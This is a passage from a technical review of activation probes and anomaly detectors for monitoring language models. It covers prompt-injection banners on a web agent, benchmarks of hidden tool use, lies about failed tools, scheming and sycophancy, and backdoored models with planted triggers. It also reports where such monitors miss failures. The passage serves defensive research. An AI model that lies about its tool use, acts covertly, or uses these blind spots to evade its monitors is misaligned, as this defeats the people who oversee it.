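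The experiment was a severe test because each probe learned from only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so any difference in style between the two predicted the label. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed decision boundary. Some of the collapse in accuracy may therefore come from all the scores shifting together, which would leave their ranking useful.

Li, Fan and Zhuang studied attacks on a model that operates websites. They replayed 80 recorded tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both text and images, and inserted a malicious instruction at one step of each task. In one version, the instruction was a banner drawn over the screenshot. A linear probe separated those steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then drew other banners in the same place, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

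| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe thus responded mainly to the presence of text in a banner. It ranked the attack above the harmless instruction in 90% of matched pairs, so it may also have detected some of the meaning, but the researchers used only five harmless instructions. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text ran from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference is still possible.

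In the other versions, the researchers hid the malicious instruction in the page's underlying text or in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given only four numbers, such as the step and the prompt's length, scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean example by design. A live monitor would not have that number, so the perfect score reflects a flaw in the test and does not show that the classifier would work in practice. When the researchers inserted harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe tended to score it higher than the attack.

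### Choosing examples that teach the right thing

Builders can remove some cues, such as topic, by pairing examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) pairs a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt in most of its tests for harmful replies. A probe that recognises only the topic scores no better than chance on these pairs.

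A probe can also use the origin of the text as a cue. Real failures are often rare, so builders train on off-policy examples, which the monitored model did not write. If every failure is off-policy and the model wrote every normal example, the probe can learn to detect text that the model would be unlikely to write. It would then miss failures that the model produces on its own. Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues found that the effect of the generation method varied greatly by behaviour and was largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

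Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, labelled for whether they contain a knowing falsehood. In the parts where models wrote their own lies, they added off-policy examples so that the label could not be inferred from a transcript's origin. They also balanced the two classes and controlled for length and number of messages. Almost all the transcripts were off-policy for the monitored models, but probes trained on them still worked on agents acting on their own. Off-policy training can therefore succeed, at least with data this varied.

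The number of examples a probe needs depends on what it has to detect. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, and tested them on three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. For Gemma-3-27B, with prompts that described the kinds of test conversation, the high-stakes probes stopped improving at 110–170 examples. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes by a few hundredths, and that of the instruction probes by up to 0.21.

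The difference came mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on another. Within a single kind of conversation, probes for all three targets made half their total improvement with a median of 7 to 11 generated examples. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind scored 0.98 on the other generated kinds, while an instruction probe scored 0.80. With real conversations, these scores fell to 0.87 and 0.59. The six kinds of instruction failure included unjustified refusals and contradictions of a supplied document, and training on one kind gave limited help in detecting another. A builder can run this transfer test before collecting more data. If transfer is poor, adding new kinds of failure will help more than adding examples of the old ones.

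These small training sets were often enough, even though Gemma's activations have thousands of coordinates. In the whitened model, ten examples of a shift of 5 give a recall of only 13%. Real examples probably shift activations further than in that model, or vary in fewer directions that matter.

Researchers can test a probe more strictly than with an ordinary held-out test by training it on all datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this with 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chats. They report that in earlier work by Fomin, AUROC was 8–16 points lower on left-out datasets than on held-out examples from the training datasets, a drop that the ordinary test alone would not reveal.

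### Richer probes

A linear probe cannot detect every pattern. If half the failures lie near (2, −2) and half near (−2, 2), their average is the normal mean, (0, 0), so the linear discriminant's weights are all zero. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can detect both groups with two internal units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The sum of the two units is 4 at the center of each group and 0 at the normal mean.

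An MLP's extra flexibility requires many more parameters. With 4,096 input coordinates, an MLP with 256 hidden units has about a million, while a linear probe has 4,097. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that non-linear probes vary considerably with the random seed used in training. The researchers trained many versions and chose between them using validation data from a different distribution than the test data. An MLP can also rely on misleading cues. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the MLP and the linear classifiers all had accuracies of only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites.

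Another choice is how to combine tokens. Averaging is simplest, but a brief failure disappears in a long text. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the others score 0, the average is 0.1. An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily:

score = Σ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xⱼ).

The vector q sets each token's weight and v sets its score. Suppose the bad token scores 10 and has q·x = 5, while 99 other tokens have 0 for both. The bad token then has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148, the others have a combined weight of 99, and the weighted average score is 6.0. With 9,999 other tokens, the average drops to 0.15. Taking the highest token score gives 10 in both cases, but then a single misread token can cause a false alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a compromise, which is to average the scores within short windows of neighbouring tokens and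 take the highest average.

A probe can also read several layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Their simplest method averaged separate linear probes, and their most flexible one was a small transformer that combined information across tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, these and two intermediate designs detected hidden side tasks with AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, however, the transformer reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. Performance was still improving at 153,000 examples, so someone with a few hundred has much less reason to expect the larger probe to help.

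David and Fomin improved probes by changing the text that the model reads. They appended a short instruction to classify the user's message, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and removed it before the model replied. For a probe that read one position, the mean AUROC on datasets left out of training rose by 3 to 4 points on two of the three models. On the third, it was already near the maximum and rose by less than one point. The probe ranked messages no better when the instruction asked for the labels "malicious" and "benign" than when it asked for "A" and "B" without saying what they meant, but the meaningful labels improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

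### Accessible information, not new information

The meaningless labels tell the model nothing about whether a request is malicious. They can only make information that the model already has easier for the probe to read. Gao gives a formal version of the earlier point that activations follow from the input and the weights. Let O be everything an observer can see, A = f(O) the activation that a fixed model computes from it, and Y the property to detect. Then

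I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. The proof takes one step, because any rule h(A) is also a rule h(f(O)) on the original input.

The result applies only if O includes everything that determines the activation. A reader who cannot see the system prompt, the model's hidden reasoning or its weights may learn something new from a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed such a case with two fine-tuned models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. The transcripts have the same structure and no text monitor could identify the lying model, but a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. The difference comes from the weights, which affect the activations but do not appear in the text.

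Probes can also miss accessible information. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time, including on the two harmful datasets where the probes had failed. Gao therefore requires comparing a probe with a competitive detector that has the same visible information at the same moment. A high AUROC shows that a probe can read something related to the target, but the probe must outperform that detector on held-out data to show that reading activations improves prediction.

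## Testing on unfamiliar inputs, harmful and harmless

Builders want a monitor to catch failures they have not yet seen. A fair test includes kinds of failure they did not use to build the monitor, along with harmless inputs that are just as unfamiliar.

### What to leave out and what to add

The builder has to keep the tested failure out of the reference set and any labelled training data, and must not use it to choose the layer, settings or threshold. As with probes, the builder has to leave out whole sources, not just individual examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to detect attacks and tested them on harmless emails from the Enron archive. The probes flagged 0.8% of these emails when the training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin left out the whole archive.

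Tests need unfamiliar harmless inputs because, without them, a detector of novelty can get the same score as a detector of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts. It uses general-purpose text embeddings instead of the monitored model's activations, and checks how a new text's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. The researchers describe the reference data as English, yet one version detected toxic text in 14 languages with an AUROC of about 0.98. But the harmless examples in these comparisons came from the same collections as the reference data, so a detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language would also have scored well on the 13 languages other than English.

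### Near and far

Researchers call an unfamiliar input "far" if it comes from an entirely different domain, and "near" if it closely resembles familiar data but belongs to a new category. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on some dog breeds, for which vehicles would be far and other breeds near.

The Mahalanobis distance often does well on far sets and badly on near ones, as Ren and colleagues found with images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that it improved most methods on far images but worsened them on near ones, and recommends testing on both. In the whitened Gaussian model, the distance detected 99.6% of shifts of 22 but only 11% of shifts of 10. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a recall of 55%, which is far from the recall for either size.

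A detector can miss an unfamiliar request that differs only slightly from familiar ones. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes a virtual assistant that could send text messages but not read them. Given a request to read a friend's text message, the detector accepted it as familiar.

### The MOOD benchmark

Developers train guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure their training didn't cover. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets of failures that they excluded from training.

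Four of the seven involve unfamiliar prompts:

- In jailbreaks, the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it with a simple letter substitution.
- In deception about missing or failed tools, the assistant invents a tool or reports success after an error.
- In hidden tool use, the assistant does something extra without telling the user. In one example, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone else before answering.
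- In insecure code, the assistant completes a program in a way that leaves it open to attack.

The other three pair familiar kinds of prompt with unfamiliar replies. In scheming, the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful hidden goal and how to avoid suspicion. In extreme sycophancy, the assistant flatters the user excessively, and in controlling replies, it nudges the user towards self-damaging behaviour.

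To check whether the training data contained these failures, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it for each failure's defining property. The model usually flagged under 1% of conversations, mostly by mistake, but it flagged 7.8% for controlling replies. Such failures may still have appeared in the text originally used to train the underlying language models. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training, which the researchers controlled.

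They compared several additions to the guard model. One was the Mahalanobis distance of its final-layer activation at the last token. Another was perplexity, averaged over the conversation, from a model trained to predict safe conversations. They combined the scores as

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar failures did not affect the choice. A confident mistake by the guard model can still cancel out a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 4. A conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 90 gets a combined score of 5 and raises an alarm. With a guard score of −8, which means the guard model is more confident that the conversation is safe, the same distance gives a combined score of only 1 and raises no alarm.

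### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor uses a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
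| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
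| Harmless Swahili conversations | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The published averages, such as the 38.8% and 44.8% quoted at the start, include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth set. Across the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall is about seven points lower, but using the Mahalanobis distance raises it by 6.8 points instead of 6.0.

Nearly all of that gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies. Recall on both kinds of tool deception and on insecure code stayed below 10%, and adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance made these three results worse. Feng and colleagues explain that a false report about a tool contains only a few surprising words, which barely change the average over the whole conversation, whereas flattery makes many words surprising.

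The distance raised the published average on all six models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7% with both detectors added, slightly more than the 36.0% averaged by a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector. But the gain depends heavily on the false-positive rate. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 1.2 points at a rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%.

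More varied training data helped with some failures. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the one left out, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% for hidden tool use, but reached only 1.9% for insecure code.

The combined detector flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation, which lay far from the reference set, but missed most of the harmful conversations near it. Other additions gave a better balance between gain and false alarms. Adding perplexity instead gave about 70% of the Mahalanobis distance's gain in the published average, with 10.9% false alarms on Swahili. Feng and colleagues also asked a language model how certain it was that each conversation was acceptable. Adding that score gave 40% of the gain, with 1.1% false alarms on Swahili.

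### What the activations keep and what they merge

How well the Mahalanobis distance worked depended on which activations it used. With activations from the original Gemma model, before guard training, the published average was at most 40.0%, barely above the guard model alone. The better detector was fitted only to safe conversations, but labelled unsafe examples had shaped the representation it used.

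That training can also erase distinctions that the guard model does not need. Feng and colleagues plotted the leading principal components of activations from their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own score. The tool-deception and insecure-code conversations lay farther from the line, and the distance produced its largest relative gains in recall on them.

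Those relative gains are misleading because recall started near zero. On that model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% for missing or failed tools. Recall for jailbreaks rose far more in absolute terms, from 32.0% to 54.2%. A group can look separate in a plot of a few directions but still not be far enough from normal across all directions to raise an alarm. The guard model also scored most of these conversations as safe, which offsets the distance in the combined score.

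When the detector flags a lie about a failed tool call, it might be responding to the failure rather than the lie. Feng and colleagues say that a failed tool call is unfamiliar because tool calls in the training data always succeed, so an honest reply about the error would be unfamiliar too. MOOD's only harmless unfamiliar set is in Swahili, so it doesn't test whether the detector distinguishes honest reports of errors from false ones. Pairing each lie with an honest reply to the same error would test this.

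### Why twenty examples were enough

Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, which cut false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Twenty examples among tens of thousands barely move the mean, but they can greatly increase the variance in one direction.

Suppose the reference set has n whitened examples, and the builder adds k more that all share a shift of length Δ. The variance along that shift rises from 1 to about 1 + kΔ²/n. The shift's contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance therefore falls from Δ² to

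Δ² / (1 + kΔ²/n).

With 40,000 reference examples, 20 additions and a shift of 100, the variance rises to 6, so the contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,670. With 4,096 coordinates, the typical distance of a Swahili conversation would fall from 119 to 76, which is within the usual range of Feng and colleagues' distances, so the conversation would no longer stand out.

The remedy works less well for harmless inputs that are only moderately unusual, which can require more added examples than very unusual ones. With a shift of 20, the same 20 additions raise the variance only to 1.2, and the contribution falls from 400 to 333. In the Gaussian model, the average score is then still above the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Reducing the contribution to 100 would take about 300 additions.

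The calculation also assumes that the new inputs differ from the old ones in a single direction. This is plausible for translations of familiar conversations, where little changes except the language. But real Swahili speakers would also ask about different things, and each additional direction of variation would need its own examples.

Adding conversations to the reference set can also make the detector miss failures. If 20 harmful conversations with a large common shift are added unnoticed, the detector will treat that kind of failure as normal. Even harmless additions can hide failures that lie in the same direction. For instance, adding honest replies to tool errors would make the errors familiar, so a lie about an error would look less unusual.

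When nobody has anticipated a kind of unfamiliar input, examples of it can be added only after the false alarms have begun. If Swahili made up 0.5% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to only about 1.5%, but a third of all false alarms would come from those few users. An operator who watched only the overall rate could easily miss the problem. Someone has to notice the pattern, confirm that the conversations are harmless and add examples, then repeat this for the next language, document format or profession. Each repair may be easy, but however many are made, the next unfamiliar group may still trigger false alarms.

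### False alarms in other tests

False-positive rates can vary widely on ordinary text from new sources. Fomin left out each of five harmless datasets in turn. The linear probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a collection of written instructions, but 7.6% of a set of varied prompts and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A detector that compared Mahalanobis distances to the average harmless and average malicious activation had lower false-positive rates on all five, including 7.3% on Enron. But it caught 34% of one set of email attacks, while the probe caught 71%. Fomin did not set the two detectors to the same false-positive rate, so some of the difference may come from where each threshold was set.

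Other tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separated harmful prompts from routine requests better than from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a request for an email asking a user for login details. Ganguly and colleagues used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. With thresholds that caught 95% of harmful prompts, the two versions of their detector flagged 22% and 25% of the harmless ones. Standard novelty scores on text embeddings flagged at least 68%, but Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, flagged 15%.

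*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model's activations while it writes its reply, comparing their Mahalanobis distances to harmless and malicious examples. A suspicious score triggers a check by a language model. On Vicuna-7B, ordinary requests triggered an average of 0.06 checks each, while harmless requests on sensitive subjects triggered 0.47. The monitor raised the false-positive rate on harmless requests by 18.4 percentage points without the language model's check and by 1.0 point with it.

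A detector that rarely flags one kind of harmless prompt can still flag another kind often. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless and malicious reference examples change from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that looked malicious.

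In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK on prompts from real users. They set its threshold to flag 5% of Dolly's instructions, then ran MTK on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the model. A linear probe with a threshold set the same way flagged 12% to 20%. On Llama 2, setting MTK's threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but reduced average detection across 12 kinds of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%.

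Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to fix a detection gap by changing the reference set. MTK caught only 0.2% of one kind of attack on Llama 3, so they replaced 200 of its malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling that attack. Recall rose to 100%, but average recall on the other 11 kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the targeted attack from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK compares neighbours instead of fitting one Gaussian, so Feng and colleagues' Swahili repair may not have the same side effects. But to find out, a builder has to rerun the whole test after each change to the reference set, including on the kinds of input the change was not meant to affect.

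## Testing on backdoors and planted behaviour

Backdoor tests measure whether a detector can flag unusual behaviour on otherwise ordinary inputs, rather than inputs that are themselves unusual, such as a jailbreak or a Swahili conversation. The researcher trains a model to behave normally on most inputs and differently when a trigger is present, then fits the detector only to activations from normal inputs. The researcher then runs the detector on a mix of new normal inputs and triggered ones, and checks whether the triggered ones score higher. Because the researcher chose the trigger, they know which inputs the detector should flag.

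Earlier work searched the training data instead. The spectral signatures method (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) finds the direction in which the activations of a class's training examples vary most, and removes the examples farthest along it. Poisoned examples tend to lie far along this direction because they share a shift. If 5% of a class share a shift of 10 whitened units, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 5.75. A monitor that judges each input as it arrives can't measure this increase because it doesn't have a group of poisoned examples.

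### Right answers for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano introduced a more general version of the problem in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or extracting information that a model holds internally.) Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model also predicts a diamond on camera, but because a robber will replace the real one with a fake. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the second case, in which the output looks right but the model produced it for a different reason.

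Looking for unusual processing differs from looking for odd inputs, because a model may process an odd input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center hoped to write a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether that explanation still accounted for each new output, but at the time it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Activation detectors measure the distance from normal activations instead, which is a much cruder substitute.

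Christiano proposed backdoors as a test because they give a model two distinct mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a detector tells them apart. Recognising a triggered input when it arrives should also be "radically easier" than working out whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

### The quirky models

Johnston and colleagues based their models, which were trained to follow a faulty rule for some personal names, on a simpler test from 2023. In that test, EleutherAI, an AI research group, used only two names, "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for the faulty rule. EleutherAI fitted a detector to easy Alice questions, tested it on hard Alice and Bob questions, and got an average AUROC of 0.95.

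But a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising one name, so the researchers switched to 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance detector scored an average of 0.871 in EleutherAI's first update on this work and 0.816 in the later paper by Johnston and colleagues.

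The researchers had kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a final check. Its average AUROC was only 0.741, and the results were uneven across tasks. The table shows the AUROC for each task, averaged over several detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
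| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Some of Llama's low scores occurred because there was little to detect. On hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, the model had not learned to answer differently for the two sets of names. The science questions were also severely flawed because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". But Llama did learn the faulty rule for city populations, and detection there was no better than chance. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

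The cases closest to Christiano's problem are those where Alice's and Bob's answers agree, because the model gives Alice's answer while using Bob's rule. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on these cases and 0.790 on those where the answers differ. But the detector may have responded to the type of name instead of the rule. On modular addition, Mistral never properly learned to answer differently for the two sets of names, yet the detectors still averaged an AUROC of 0.878.

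More flexible scores did not help. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance computed on the output of a normalising flow averaged 0.737, as did a count of the sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the reference set. The flow's own density averaged only 0.581. Both the flow and the autoencoder came from Llama before it was fine-tuned, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, the feature count and the plain Mahalanobis distance tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99. On Mistral, a probe for common misconceptions, modelled on earlier probes for "sleeper agents", averaged 0.642.

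Detectors did better when they could examine all the test examples together, without labels. The best such score, quantum entropy, uses directions in which the test examples vary more than the reference set. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. If half the test examples share a shift of 5, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 7.25, which helps the detector find it. If only one example in 1,000 has the shift, the variance rises to about 1.025, which is too small a change to detect among thousands of directions. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch rare failures.

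### How far apart the groups are

One measure largely predicted where the Mahalanobis distance would work. EleutherAI took the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, and divided it by the total variance of both groups together:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (sum of the variances of all coordinates).

Suppose there are 4,096 whitened coordinates, and the Bob activations are shifted by 5 from the Alice ones, so the squared distance between the group averages is 25. Each group has a total variance of 4,096. If the groups are equally large, the gap between their averages adds 25 / 4 = 6.25 to the variance of the combined data, so S is 25 / 4,102, or about 0.006. The table gives S for other shifts, with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in this Gaussian model.

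| Length of the shift | S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| 6.4 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.78 |
| 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.999 |

The experimental results followed a similar curve. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1, except on the flawed science questions. Activations in both models have 4,096 coordinates, and the cut-offs would probably differ for other sizes. In the Gaussian model with 100 coordinates, an S of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.69.

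S also ignores the direction of the shift. Suppose one coordinate has variance 99 and another has variance 1. A shift of 3 along either coordinate gives an S of 0.088, but it adds 0.09 to the squared Mahalanobis distance along the first and 9 along the second. This may be why detectors on a few of Mistral's layers did well despite a low S.

A builder cannot compute S without examples of the failure. EleutherAI tried a substitute that does not need them, the variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

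### Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

Two methods from 2026 measure something other than where an activation lies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs. They repeatedly made small changes to the model's weights and recorded each input's loss after each change. The loss measures how poorly the altered model predicts the original model's output. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together.

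Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 under four small changes to the model's weights. A new input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because each loss is exactly doubled. Another input, with losses of 0.70, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, has a correlation of 0 with it. The detector averages an input's correlations with all the trusted examples and flags the input if the average is low.

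Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it should rely mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect normal outputs. They therefore expect triggered inputs to have low correlations. They checked this reasoning in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions accounted for 90% of clean inputs' sensitivity to the weights, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs.

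They then fine-tuned language models to give a fixed hostile reply to inputs containing a trigger. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | With unit-length vectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
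| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The contextual trigger is the most informative case. The model followed it 97% of the time, but the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, and the best activation detector in the comparison reached only 0.761. The Mahalanobis distance may have performed poorly partly because the sample was small. On Llama, the researchers fitted it to about 4,400 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, using a little shrinkage. A larger reference set might narrow the gap.

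Functional attribution also did well on image classifiers. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, its best single-input version had an average defence rating of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best earlier method. The rating combines the fall in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy on clean images, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. For each single-input detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires triggered examples. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, instead of 5%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

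Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in a quirky addition task, where Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. But they used equally hard questions for fitting and testing, and a version of the method that processes all the test inputs together. Older detectors often did very well on addition too. The result doesn't show whether functional attribution would have solved the city-population task on Llama.

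The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor with a low threshold first, and using functional attribution only to check the inputs it flags. But functional attribution then can't catch triggered inputs that the first monitor misses. If the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a first monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 that flags 20% of normal inputs would flag only about 26% of triggered ones.

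### Scoring changes between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, developed a much cheaper detector, which scores how activations change from one layer to the next. It works at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply:

1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's, which leaves what that layer added to the residual stream.
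2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of each difference with a diagonal covariance matrix, estimated from 200 clean examples.
3. Convert each layer's distance to a number of standard deviations above or below its normal value.
4. Combine these numbers in a second Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and raise an alarm if the result is above the threshold.

This design avoids estimating a huge covariance matrix. For a 32-layer model, the second matrix has 528 separate entries, compared with about 8.4 million for a full matrix on 4,096 coordinates. The first step also removes what earlier layers wrote, so ordinary differences in content may hide less of what each layer does.

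The researchers tested 56 backdoors, one for each combination of four models, seven kinds of trigger and two planted behaviours (negative replies and refusals). The triggers included single words, prefixes, and changes of grammar or style. Without a defence, the attacks worked 98–100% of the time on average.

| Model | Attacks that still worked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
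| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |

One backdoor on each of the last two models accounts for much of the difference. In both cases, about 77% of attacks got through, and the model showed the planted behaviour even without the trigger. Min and colleagues therefore leave these two backdoors out of their main averages, which fall to 1.3% and 4.2%. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of hidden triggers, but the two cases also show that most attacks can get through when the behaviour to be detected is already part of normal activity.

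The false-positive rates exceed the researchers' target of 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to having only 200 clean examples, but the way they reused those examples may also have contributed. To set the threshold, they left out each example in turn when estimating the second covariance matrix, but apparently not when estimating the averages and spreads in step 2. In a Gaussian model with 4,096 coordinates, this makes a new example's distance about 0.6 greater on average than that of an example used in fitting, which is almost as large as the spread of normal distances, 0.7. The effect would probably be smaller with real activations.

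Using every layer avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one. The most informative layer ranged from the 3rd to the 45th, depending on the model and the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that read only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of attacks, while the full method missed 0.9%. But when one layer holds most of the signal, ordinary variation in the others can dilute it. For one refusal backdoor on Llama, the single-layer detector missed 0.5% of attacks and the full method missed 30%.

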